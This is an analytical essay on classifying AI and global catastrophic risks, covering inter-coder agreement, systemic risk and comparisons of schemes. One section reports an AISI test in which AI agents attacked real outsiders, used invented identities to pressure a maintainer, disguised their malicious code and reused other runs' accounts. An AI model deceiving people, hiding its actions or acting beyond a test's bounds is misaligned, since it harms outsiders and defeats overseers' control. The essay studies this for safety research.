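The Repository's team checked whether reviewers agreed on which documents to include, but not on how to classify the risks. Two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 articles in a practice round and on every full text that both read. For the classifications, one reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where necessary. *The AI risk repository* lists this among its limitations and recommends testing the scheme with outside coders.

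Such a test would need a measure that allows for luck, because two people who label risks at random will sometimes agree. The usual one is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the share of cases on which two coders agree, and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

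Suppose two coders classify 100 risks by intent and by timing, and agree on 80 of them each time:

| | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Labels each coder uses | 50 intentional, 50 unintentional | 90 after deployment, 10 before |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

For intent, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%, so the coders' 80% agreement is 30 points above chance, out of a possible 50. For timing, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, which is higher than the 80% they achieved. Each coder marks ten risks as "before deployment", but they never choose the same one, so they agree on 80 risks only because both choose "after deployment" so often.

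By a common convention, a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 indicates "substantial" agreement and anything higher is "almost perfect". But a high overall kappa can hide low agreement on individual categories. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies how people respond to AI incidents, two annotators reached substantial agreement overall, but their kappa was only 0.17 for one subcategory, protections against conflicts of interest.

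### What the available figures show

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to checking the Repository's classifications. Rao and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o the descriptions from an earlier version of the database and asked it to choose among the seven domains. It matched the human coders 83% of the time. If it used each domain about as often as they did, chance agreement would be roughly 17%, and kappa would be about 0.8.

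That is a good result, and Rao and colleagues argue that many of the mismatches were not errors. One description concerned a system that works perfectly but is used for a purpose its creators did not intend. The Repository puts this under AI system safety and failures, while GPT-4o chose malicious use. Both answers are reasonable, but the coders had to pick one, so an overlap between categories looked like a disagreement. The comparison covers only the seven broad domains, so it does not show whether coders agree on entity, intent or timing.

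In *Unmitigated?*, human coders read passages from company reports and decided whether each one acknowledged any AI risk. Kappa ranged from 0.43 to 0.72 between pairs of people, and from 0.64 to 0.88 between the language model and individual people. Deciding which of 24 risks a passage describes is presumably harder, so people would probably agree less on it.

*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) compares a language model's labels with human labels on 474 mentions of AI in companies' annual reports. Coders could choose several labels, so the study measures overlap, which is the number of labels both coders chose divided by the number that either chose. If one coder chooses cyberattacks and fraud and another chooses fraud and privacy, the overlap is one third. The average was 0.73 for the broad type of mention, but only 0.33 for a list of ten risk categories. Much of the gap seems to come from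 the model adding labels, often valid ones, that the human annotator had left out. Letting a risk have several places avoids arbitrary choices, but coders may then disagree about how many to give it.

### Real incidents leave less over

Past events may be easier to classify than the descriptions of what might happen that mostly make up the Repository. The AI Incident Database shows the results of an automatic classification of 988 incidents on the same three axes, which also allowed "Other". On entity, 8 incidents were classified as "Other", with 12 on intent and 8 on timing. That is about 1% on each axis, compared with 20 to 30% in the Repository.

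One explanation is that a news report usually identifies somebody who did something at a particular time. Another is that the software tends to give definite answers where a careful person would hesitate. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody has published a human classification of the same incidents on these axes.

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defines the axes without an "Other". It classifies each incident as caused by a human or an AI system, as intentional or unintentional, and as occurring before or after deployment, which gives eight causal types. An incident has exactly one causal type but may have several domains, so RiskNet makes the same compromise as the Repository.

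This collection of incidents is much larger than earlier ones. A language model went through millions of news reports related to AI, mostly in English and Chinese, and found about 777,000 that described a risk. It kept the 264,776 that described a specific event, and other software then grouped these into 54,386 incidents. In a test with 351 known incidents, the grouping software produced 476 groups, so the total probably counts some events more than once.

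Zhang and colleagues created reference labels for 2,285 incidents by having a language model propose answers, which experts then reviewed. Two experts labelled each incident, and a third settled disagreements. The two experts' kappa was 0.74, which is substantial but probably higher than two people would reach from scratch, because both could see the same proposed answer and would agree whenever both left it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues report only one kappa, so it is unclear whether the experts agreed as well on intent as on timing.

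They then trained a smaller language model on these labels and used it to classify all 54,386 incidents. On incidents held back for testing, it performed as follows:

| Axis | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | 80% | 0.53 |
| Intent | 78% | 0.54 |
| Timing | 94% | 0.34 |

The F1 score combines how many cases of a category a model finds with how often it is right when it chooses that category. The low F1 score for timing, despite 94% accuracy, suggests that the model did badly on the rarer answers. In the AI Incident Database, 97% of incidents happened after deployment, so a program that always answered "after deployment" would look accurate. If the model's errors on the three axes were unrelated, it would choose the correct causal type only 59% of the time.

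### Where the ambiguous fifth goes

RiskNet probably excludes many ambiguous cases before anyone classifies them. To count as an event, a report must identify a main actor, an AI system, a type of incident, and a time or place. Only about a third of the reports on AI risks passed this screening. Zhang and colleagues had good reason to require these details, since software can't match two reports of the same event without them. But a gradual loss of human control over the economy might never appear in a report with a main actor and a date, so the risks that are most often "Other" in the Repository are also the least likely to enter RiskNet.

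The coder has to give a definite answer for any ambiguous incident that passes the screening. For an event like the 2010 flash crash, the coder would have to choose either people or algorithms as the cause, although both contributed. A count of incidents by cause would then include the crash under one of them without showing any doubt the coder had.

Some doubt also remains about whether "Other" is gone. Zhang and colleagues advise users that incidents in broad categories such as "Other" may point to new kinds of risk. This might refer to another part of the dataset, but it conflicts with a strict reading of the eight types.

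The AI Incident Database has few leftover cases, which suggests that dropping "Other" does little harm when classifying past events. This is weaker evidence for global catastrophic risks, because most have never happened and their descriptions are closer to those in the Repository, where about half have no definite answer on at least one axis.

### Labels for laws and policies

The Repository's categories are also used to classify government documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a mapping of over 1,000 laws, standards and similar texts, published in April 2026 by researchers from the MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A language model scored each document from 1 to 3 on how fully it covered each of the 24 subdomains. A document can score highly on several subdomains, so it doesn't have to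 be assigned to only one.

The researchers have not published an accuracy figure, and a systematic validation study is still under way. They chose the language model for an earlier mapping of about 950 documents by comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. That mapping put "governance failure" among the most covered risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now warns that the model did not interpret the category reliably enough to trust this result. The model may have counted documents that govern AI as documents about governance failing. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* also notes that the model tends to overstate coverage when a document uses governance language.

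Errors like these can spread to later research. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) already uses the scores to compare federal policy with the needs of different industries.

### A test that could settle the dispute

None of these studies compares one kind of scheme with another. A direct test would have coders who had not designed any of the schemes apply several of them to the same cases, such as Critch and Russell's tree, Yampolskiy's grid, Hendrycks and colleagues' list and Chin's seven axes. The cases should include past events, such as the flash crash, and scenarios, such as the production web. Coders should not see anyone else's answers or a machine's suggestions. When they choose "Other", they should record whether no answer fitted, several did, or the description was too vague.

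The researchers would need to measure agreement on each question as well as on the final category. Suppose two coders agree on any one question 90% of the time, and their disagreements are unrelated. They would choose the same cell in a three-axis grid 73% of the time, and the same profile on seven axes only 48% of the time. The second figure sounds poor, but on average the coders would still agree on more than six of the seven answers. (Even one person can find seven axes hard to apply consistently, as the discrepancies between Chin's table and text show.)

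Disagreements matter more in a tree, because coders who answer an early question differently don't go on to the same later questions. Two coders might agree on what happened in the flash crash but disagree on whether any one group was "primarily" accountable. One would stop at Type 1, and the other would go on to ask what that group had expected. If most disagreements came from this question, the designers could try defining "primarily" more precisely before giving up on the tree.

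Coders could agree closely on a scheme that isn't worth using, such as one that sorts disasters by the day of the month on which they happened. Whoever runs the test should therefore also ask coders which remedies they would recommend. If people who chose different categories still recommended the same remedies, the disagreement would do little harm, and Shah and colleagues would have good reason to tolerate overlapping areas. If the remedies differed too, a scheme that gave each risk one place would hide a disagreement about what to do.

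## Do interacting risks defeat classification?

Even if coders agreed on the category of every risk, the categories could give a misleading picture of how catastrophes happen. Suppose a country keeps six months of food in reserve. A failed harvest would use up four months of the reserve, and so would a halt to imports. The country could survive either one, so an official who assessed them separately would call each minor. If both happened in the same year, people would go without food for two months.

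If a failed harvest and a halt to imports each have a 10% chance of happening in a given year, independently of each other, they will coincide about once a century. But a bad harvest can lead exporting countries to restrict trade. If half of all failed harvests also brought a halt to imports, the famine they cause together would come about once every 20 years. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that when risks interact, analysts cannot simply carry over the losses they estimated for each scenario in isolation. They do not claim that combined risks always differ from the sum of their parts.

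One objection to classifying risks at all is that sorting catastrophes into separate cells misdescribes them if they come from stresses that build up and set one another off. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, suggest as a rule of thumb that humanity faces "global catastrophic risk – not risks". On this view, nuclear weapons, climate change and AI all contribute to one overall risk.

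### From a small shock to a global catastrophe

Arnscheidt and colleagues start with hazards, which are events or processes that could directly cause harm. Asteroids come from outside the "global system", the worldwide web of economic, political and cultural relations. Many of the most serious hazards come from within it, because companies and governments profit from activities that create them. For example, 78 fossil fuel producers account for over 70% of all the carbon dioxide people have emitted.

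The damage a hazard does depends on how vulnerable the system is. Arnscheidt and colleagues think the world has become more vulnerable as it has become more connected. They borrow a thought experiment about 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if they fall, they all fall at once. Food production also relies on fewer staple grains than it used to, and most people now depend on industrial farming to survive.

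Amplification occurs when a hazard does far more harm than its direct impact. Arnscheidt and colleagues compare the global system to a ball resting in a valley. After a small push, the ball rolls back because stabilising feedback dampens the disturbance. A harder push sends it over the ridge, and destabilising feedback then carries it down the other side. In 2021, for example, a single container ship blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade, though few lists of hazards would have included such an event.

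The last part of the account is latent risk, which stays dormant until conditions change. If civilization collapsed, survivors might be unable to rebuild industry because people have already burned most of the easily accessible fossil fuels. A hazard could therefore lead eventually to extinction without making the Earth uninhabitable.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, had earlier drawn on disaster studies to write the risk as a product:

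Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Exposure is the contact between a hazard and a vulnerability. An earthquake endangers a city only if its buildings or institutions would fail (vulnerability) and the city lies in an earthquake zone (exposure). Because the three factors multiply, a minor hazard can be as dangerous as a spectacular one if vulnerability and exposure are large enough, but some hazard, however small, is still needed to trigger the harm. Vulnerability hardly matters for a few extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that made the planet uninhabitable.

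Liu and colleagues worry that dealing with hazards one at a time creates a false sense of safety. Humanity might prevent nuclear war, then fall to social strife or ecosystem collapse a few decades later. Reducing one risk can also increase another. For example, AI surveillance might catch someone engineering a pandemic but could also help a dictator find opponents.

### AI harms that build up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies this reasoning to AI. It distinguishes decisive catastrophes, in which a superintelligent system abruptly destroys humanity or its prospects, from accumulative ones, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

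Kasirzadeh's example of an accumulative catastrophe is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and propaganda and surveillance have destroyed much of people's trust in institutions. Then events move quickly:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents.
2. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable.
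3. Riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order.
4. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

Classifying this scenario only as a cyberattack would leave out why society failed to recover. In a healthier society, the same attack might have caused a serious but temporary crisis. Kasirzadeh describes a "risk fragmentation problem", in which some frameworks cover social harms and others cover extinction, leaving gaps where harms can accumulate unnoticed. One objection is that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is connected enough to collapse everywhere at once. The scenario illustrates how this could happen but not how likely it is, and Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations to test the idea.

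*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could gradually lose influence over economies, cultures and states, without a sudden event or an AI system that plots to take power. These systems serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on human work. About 60% of US economic output pays for labour. If AI replaced most workers, companies and governments would need people less. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies might listen to its citizens less, as often happens in states funded mainly by oil revenue.

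Changes in one system would spread to the others. Companies that automated would grow richer and could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which would let them automate further. Attempts to help could shift the problem elsewhere. If the state supported everyone who had lost a job, citizens would come to depend on the state just as it stopped depending on their taxes. As in the production web, all of this could happen even if every AI system did what its users asked.

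Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who expect AI to take their jobs may organize against it before it does, and their resistance could slow or reverse the process. This criticism is somewhat overstated, since Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect economic and political pressures to weaken it. Still, interactions can prevent catastrophes as well as cause them, so interaction does not by itself raise the total risk.

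### Classifying the steps

One reply to the objection is to classify each step of a scenario instead of the whole. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example in which competition leads a company to spend less on information security. One of its models leaks, and somebody with malicious intent uses it to cause harm. No single label fits the whole story, but most of the steps are easy to place:

| Step | Hendrycks and colleagues' category | Shah and colleagues' area | What might interrupt it |
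|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race to develop AI | AI race | Structural risks | Safety rules that bind every competitor |
| One company neglects security and its model leaks | Organizational risks | No clear area | Better information security |
| Somebody uses the model to cause harm | Malicious use | Misuse | Defences against the attack itself, such as early detection of a new disease |

Labelling each step separately works well for a simple chain, and it gives three places to intervene instead of the one a single label would give. The steps have to stay in order, however, because an earlier step can make the usual remedies for a later one ineffective. "Misuse" is the right label for the last step, but access limits and monitoring no longer work once people can run a leaked model on their own computers.

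Feedback loops are harder to divide up. In another of Hendrycks and colleagues' examples, researchers under competitive pressure mistake general improvements in AI for progress on safety. More capable models then arrive sooner, which intensifies the competition and leaves less time to learn how to control them. Because the competition is both a cause and a result, a list of steps has no natural beginning or end.

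Gradual disempowerment has few distinct harmful steps to classify. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers has harmed nobody, and neither has a government that uses AI to draft regulations. Sorting such changes by the system they affect, as Kulveit and colleagues do, is more useful than labelling every decision "structural", because it suggests what to measure. For the economy, they propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and for culture, how much of the most popular content people still create themselves.

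### Recording interactions in a scheme

Arnscheidt and colleagues do not think their account refutes the grids. They list Avin and colleagues' three axes and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' layers of defence among several frameworks that "complement each other". An axis for spread or vulnerability records part of an interaction. For Kasirzadeh's scenario, for example, Avin and colleagues' grid would show that electricity and finance both failed and that the damage spread through human networks.

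But the entries would be the same if the market crash had come first and caused the blackouts. The order matters because it determines whether protecting the power grids would have saved the markets. Chin's label "non-linear" is even less informative, since it indicates feedback but not what affects what.

People compiling a list of risks can also consider interactions when they choose its entries. Stauffer and colleagues chose the ten hazards in their UN report from a list of 302. According to *What could go wrong?*, they looked for hazards that could set off a cascade when combined with vulnerabilities and exposures. An official who used this test might keep both the failed harvest and the halt to imports, which judging each event only by its own severity would have excluded.

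Researchers who emphasize interactions between risks often classify the interactions themselves. Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities and exposures into four types each. Arnscheidt and colleagues describe earlier work on "synchronous failure" that identifies three patterns: "long fuse big bang", "simultaneous stresses" and "ramifying cascade". *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) has separate categories for dangers that depend on events early in a system's life and for those that appear as the behaviour of its parts converges. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds that no EU instrument requires a taxonomy for systems made of several AI agents, which may cause harm even when every part follows the rules. It recommends developing such a taxonomy. The systemic objection is therefore a strong argument against classifying risks by hazard alone, but a much weaker one against classifying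 them at all.

A scheme should not, however, list an interaction beside its own ingredients as if they were separate events. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, name five catastrophic risks from AI:

- takeover by a misaligned system
- misuse of an aligned one
- a war to stop a rival from obtaining AGI
- accumulative risk
- a gradual takeover by aligned systems

They call these five risks independent, explaining that each rests on different assumptions, so doubting one gives little reason to doubt the rest. But one event could still cause another. A war over AGI might trigger an accumulative collapse, for example, and adding up the five probabilities would count that catastrophe twice.

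### Drawing the connections

Diagrams can show order and loops, which cells cannot. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses both methods, grouping risks into six clusters and modeling how problems in one cluster lead to problems in others. Arnscheidt and colleagues explain a common notation, in which a plus sign on an arrow means that two things rise or fall together, and a minus sign means that a rise in one reduces the other. The loop from automation to wealth to political influence and back to automation would have a plus sign on every arrow. Jedlička's objection would add a loop in which automation increases protest (plus) and protest reduces automation (minus). The signs do not show which loop would have the larger effect, since that depends on the strength of each link.

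Each of Chin's pathway diagrams covers one scenario, but real risks may occur together, which Chin and other researchers call a "polycrisis". For example, an AI race might lead an authoritarian state to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on another country's autonomous weapons.

Joining the diagrams would be a large task. Chin's six risks allow 30 one-way links between pairs and 57 combinations of two or more. Nobody knows how strong most of these links are, and Arnscheidt and colleagues think it impossible to know the full state of the global system. They also admit that their framework does not work well for hazards that develop slowly or trigger one another. For such cases they point to a model by Lawrence and colleagues, in which slow stresses weaken a system before a trigger pushes it into crisis.

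Diagrams are probably most useful for studying a few scenarios closely after a simpler scheme has helped to find them. They also depend on classification, because someone has to decide which events belong in the same box.

### What past disasters could show

The dispute is partly about what caused past disasters. If most of them can each be explained fairly well by one classified cause, analysts lose little by treating risks separately. But if combinations of causes explain them much better, people who use a scheme that leaves out interactions will misjudge which risks matter.

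Arnscheidt and colleagues report that researchers agree that a particular hazard may start a society's collapse, but that feedback within the society determines how the collapse unfolds. Liu and colleagues cite historical studies in which small shocks brought down vulnerable societies. This supports the objection, but with hindsight historians can find several contributing causes for almost any disaster. Studying only the societies that collapsed also leaves out those that had the same weaknesses and survived.

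A fairer test would include near misses, and coders would record the hazards and earlier stresses in each case without knowing how it ended. Suppose that 5% of societies collapsed after a severe drought alone, 5% after a war alone, and almost none without either. If the two causes worked separately, about 10% of the societies that suffered both should have collapsed. A figure close to 10% would favour separate categories. If the figure were 40%, most of the danger in those cases would come from the combination, which neither category would capture.

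Covid-19 allows another kind of comparison, because nearly every country faced the same hazard. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2020) used the pandemic to test and refine their model. Comparing death rates between countries with similar outbreaks could help show how much the deaths depended on the virus and how much on institutions, public health and connections with the rest of the world.

AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, but the theories about gradual harm make different predictions. Kulveit and colleagues' account would look stronger if AI took over a growing share of work and governments became less responsive to voters even where people resisted. Jedlička's account would look stronger if resistance regularly restored people's influence.

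## What several axes show that one axis hides

A second axis adds detail to a scheme, but the detail is worth having only if it helps somebody find a risk or choose a better remedy. Five cases can show when it does:

- Nuclear war: two states that fear a surprise attack go to war. Smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, and harvests fail for years.
- Engineered pathogen: a small group designs a pathogen with an AI system's help and releases it on purpose.
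- Laboratory escape: a pathogen gets out of a research laboratory by accident and causes a pandemic. AI plays no part.
- Production web: automated companies gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need, as in Critch and Russell's story.
- AISI test: in July 2026, an AI model attacked a real software project while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing it.

The first four cases are hypothetical. The AISI test did no known harm, but a similar attack that succeeded could do a great deal.

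### The AISI test

AISI is a government body that tests what advanced AI models can do. Its *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In each run, an AI agent had to solve a problem on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally stop the models from launching cyberattacks. Both choices were common in such tests, but the public could not use the models in this form.

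In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the change. AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour. In October, AISI (2026) confirmed that the attack had caused no real-world harm.

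Several conditions contributed. The challenge was hard, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack a forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with these instructions. The faulty instructions are only a partial explanation, because agents also went beyond the test in some runs where they could have solved the challenge as intended. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time.

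### Five cases in thirteen schemes

The table classifies each case under the main schemes from earlier sections, on the assumption that the first four cases kill enough people to qualify under each scheme. "Outside" means the case is beyond the scheme's scope. Some entries are judgement calls, and another reader might classify a few differently.

| Scheme | Nuclear war | Engineered pathogen | Laboratory escape | Production web | AISI test |
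|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability distribution (Bostrom) | A few states (Type-2a) | Small groups (Type-1) | Small groups (no clear type) | A great many companies (closest to Type-2b) | A few organisations (no clear type) |
| Causal source (Zwetsloot and Dafoe) | Structure | Misuse | Accident | Structure | Accident |
| Avin and colleagues | Food; air currents; states fail to cooperate | Human bodies; replicators and travel; weak control of materials | Human bodies; replicators and travel; poor containment | Food, water and air; trade networks; states fail to cooperate | Software; digital networks; weak oversight of the test |
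| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Conflict, leverage, habitat | Malicious, cascading, vector | Accident, cascading, vector | Latent or commons, cascading, habitat | Accident; stopped before it spread |
| Critch and Krueger | Outside | Single/single | Outside | Multi/multi | Single/single, becoming single/multi |
| Hammond and colleagues | Outside | Outside | Outside | No clear failure mode | Mostly outside |
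| Critch and Russell | Outside | Type 5, or Types 2 to 4 | Outside | Type 1 | Outside (no harm to society) |
| Critch and Tsimerman | Outside | Intentional, by individuals | Outside | Unintentional | Outside (no deaths) |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Outside | Malicious use | Outside | AI race | Organizational risks and partly rogue AI |
| Yampolskiy | Outside | On purpose, after deployment | Outside | Independently, after deployment | By mistake or independently; stage unclear |
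| Shah and colleagues | Outside | Misuse | Outside | Structural risks | Misalignment or mistake |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Outside | Terrorism | Outside | Interactions among many agents | Human error or AI with the wrong values |
| Chin | Outside | Matches CBRN | Outside | Matches gradual loss of control | Between cyber offence and sudden loss of control |

Nine of the thirteen schemes leave out both nuclear war and the laboratory escape, because they cover only AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also wrote about AI, but their three causes apply easily to other technologies, as their railway example shows.

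A scheme that covers only AI risks is reasonable for an AI company deciding how to train a model. It is less suitable for a health ministry because it would include an engineered pathogen but not a laboratory escape, even though doctors would treat the victims of both in the same way.

The AISI test falls outside two schemes because it did too little damage. Both start from a harm and trace it back to its cause, so they exclude near misses. But a near miss can reveal as much about a weakness as a disaster does, and afterwards investigators can usually question everyone involved.

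### What capability distribution and causal source leave out

Of the two most influential short schemes, one classifies risks by capability distribution and the other by causal source. Each groups some very different cases together.

Only a few states could start a nuclear war, and if each government acts mainly from fear of the other, the war's causal source is structural. Classifying the war in these two ways draws attention to treaties and better-protected weapons, but not to storing food, although hunger could kill people in countries that took no part in the fighting. Avin and colleagues' critical-systems axis adds the food supply, which also groups the war with asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions, since they too could cause food shortages.

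The engineered pathogen and the laboratory escape look alike on the capability distribution axis, since in both a small team has a pathogen that could kill millions. The causal source axis separates them into misuse and accident, but the engineered pathogen would count as misuse whether five groups could build it or 30,000. Intelligence services might be able to watch five groups, but with 30,000 it would probably be easier to control the equipment and DNA they all need.

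For the laboratory escape, Avin and colleagues' third axis would record which precaution failed, a detail the label "accident" leaves out. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' label "cascading" shows that the outbreak would start small and give people time to respond, which neither short scheme shows.

The production web shares the label "structure" with nuclear war, but the remedies are very different. Two governments can install a hotline and negotiate directly, whereas rules for the production web have to bind all of the thousands of companies involved. Classifying risks by capability distribution shows this difference, but may make the problem look too easy. Bostrom thinks a regulator can tolerate a few polluters when damage builds up slowly. But in the production web, a few companies that met all of one another's needs might be enough to keep the harm going.

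Restricting access to the most dangerous models, as the capability distribution axis suggests, would still have let AISI run its test, because such restrictions allow trusted testers. On the causal source axis, both the test and the laboratory escape count as accidents, but they need different precautions. A laboratory can rely on strong physical barriers because a pathogen does not try to deceive people. AI testers also have to prepare for an agent that looks for ways around the barriers and for people to deceive.

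### Did the model know?

Some of the schemes' disagreement about the AISI test depends on what the model knew. Shah and colleagues separate mistakes from misalignment by whether the system knows it is causing harm. During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas" and reasoned that they were simulated, so the attack seems to count as a mistake.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the incident in a simulation. They took the model's summary of its own work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

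With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test. Even with all 16, it kept attacking in every sample when it resumed the task. In another version, the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, and it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

Neither label fits this behaviour well. The model could give the right answer when asked but did not act on it while pursuing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it finish the task, though they say this is difficult to establish. The distinction matters for the remedy because clear information that the target was real should have prevented the attack if it had been a simple mistake.

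The same research suggests that "accident" is misleading if it implies a freak event. In 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, and six of the eight models did so at least occasionally. Anthropic's later models did so much less often, but they also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

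AISI's remedies work whether "mistake" or "misalignment" is the right label. It is tightening controls on internet access, adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checking that each task has a permitted solution. The choice of label matters more in this case to Anthropic, which has to train the next model, than to AISI.

The questions about responsibility and timing don't have clear answers either. Anthropic trained the model, while AISI connected it to the internet without its usual filters. If the attack had harmed society, two people using Critch and Russell's tree could disagree on the first question, whether one group was primarily accountable. Yampolskiy asks whether the danger arose before or after deployment, which is also unclear because AISI was only testing the model, but the model was already dealing with real people.

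Critch and Krueger's multiplicity axis separates cases involving one AI system from cases involving several, a distinction most of the other schemes leave out. AISI intended each run to involve one agent working alone. But one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. An investigator who looked at each run separately could miss the connection between them.

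### Different causes, similar damage

The engineered pathogen and the laboratory escape have different causes but could do the same damage. They need different precautions, but once an outbreak has begun, vaccines and travel limits would help against both. An axis for intent is therefore much more useful for preventing outbreaks than for responding to them.

Nuclear war and the production web could both cause famine, so both belong under food in Avin and colleagues' grid. But a remedy for one may not work for the other, because the causes differ. After a nuclear war, survivors could eat mushrooms grown on dead wood, since the smoke that darkens the sky would leave the wood available. In the production web, the automated companies might take the wood, along with the water and electricity.

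### Measuring what an axis adds

Information theory offers a way to measure how much a second axis adds to the first. It measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the share of "yes" answers is *p*, the uncertainty is:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Suppose that researchers list 100 scenarios, half of them intentional. Without any other information, the intent behind a scenario picked at random carries 1 bit. Now suppose that small groups cause 50 of the scenarios and large organisations cause the other 50. How much the intent axis adds depends on how well the kind of actor predicts intent:

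| Small groups | Large organisations | Uncertainty about intent once the actor is known |
|---|---|---|
| 25 intentional, 25 not | 25 intentional, 25 not | 1 bit |
| 45 intentional, 5 not | 5 intentional, 45 not | 0.47 bits |
| 50 intentional, 0 not | 0 intentional, 50 not | 0 bits |

In the top row, knowing the actor doesn't help predict the intent, so the second axis adds a full bit of information. In the middle row, someone who knew only the actor could guess the intent correctly 90% of the time, so the second axis adds less than half a bit. In the bottom row, the second axis adds nothing, and researchers could drop it.

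The same calculation works for the five cases. If each is equally likely, identifying one takes log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Capability distribution divides them into three sets: a few actors (nuclear war and the AISI test), small groups (the two pathogens) and a great many actors (the production web). Causal source also divides them into sets of two, two and one. Either axis alone provides 1.52 bits, but no two cases share both labels, so the two axes together provide all 2.32.

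Two axes are enough to tell these cases apart, but that doesn't establish that two are enough in general, because the cases are few and were deliberately varied. Labels that distinguish risks may also leave out how to respond to them. For example, the two labels correctly identify nuclear war but don't indicate that people should store food.

A large number of bits does not make an axis useful either. Critch and Russell give a question about prime-numbered days as an example of a worthless one. In a 31-day month, 11 days are prime, so the answer carries 0.94 bits. Knowing the actor does not help predict the answer, so by this measure the question would add twice as much information as intent does in the middle row of the table.

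A better measure would be how much an axis reduces uncertainty about the remedy. Suppose the best remedy for small groups is to check customers when the harm is intentional and to improve containment when it is not. In the middle row, learning the intent behind a small group's scenario removes 0.47 bits of uncertainty about what to do, while learning the date removes none. Learning the intent also removes none for someone planning vaccines, who would do the same thing in both cases.

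Even this measure weights every scenario equally. The deadliest scenario might be one of the five in the middle row that small groups cause unintentionally. An official who guessed "intentional" for every small group would then be right about 90% of those groups' scenarios but wrong about the deadliest one.

### What an empty cell means

Every added axis multiplies the number of cells. Combining Avin and colleagues' 84 cells with Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' 105 would give 8,820, so many that most would be empty however thoroughly people had searched for risks. Even if each of the 1,725 risks in *The AI risk repository* had its own cell, about four in five cells would be empty.

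A cell can be empty for several reasons. The combination may be impossible, like a harm that somebody intends but does not foresee. It may be possible but far-fetched. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' grid, a risk with a natural origin in which someone deliberately hunts down every survivor would need something like hostile aliens. Researchers may also have considered only a few examples, as Avin and colleagues did with their eight scenarios. Or the cell may correspond to a real danger that nobody has noticed.

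Someone who finds an empty cell can try to write a scenario that fits it. If every attempt fails, it helps to record why, since the reason may not last. A cell for "small groups able to kill millions with a home-made pathogen" might once have been empty because the necessary skills were too rare, but AI assistance could change that.

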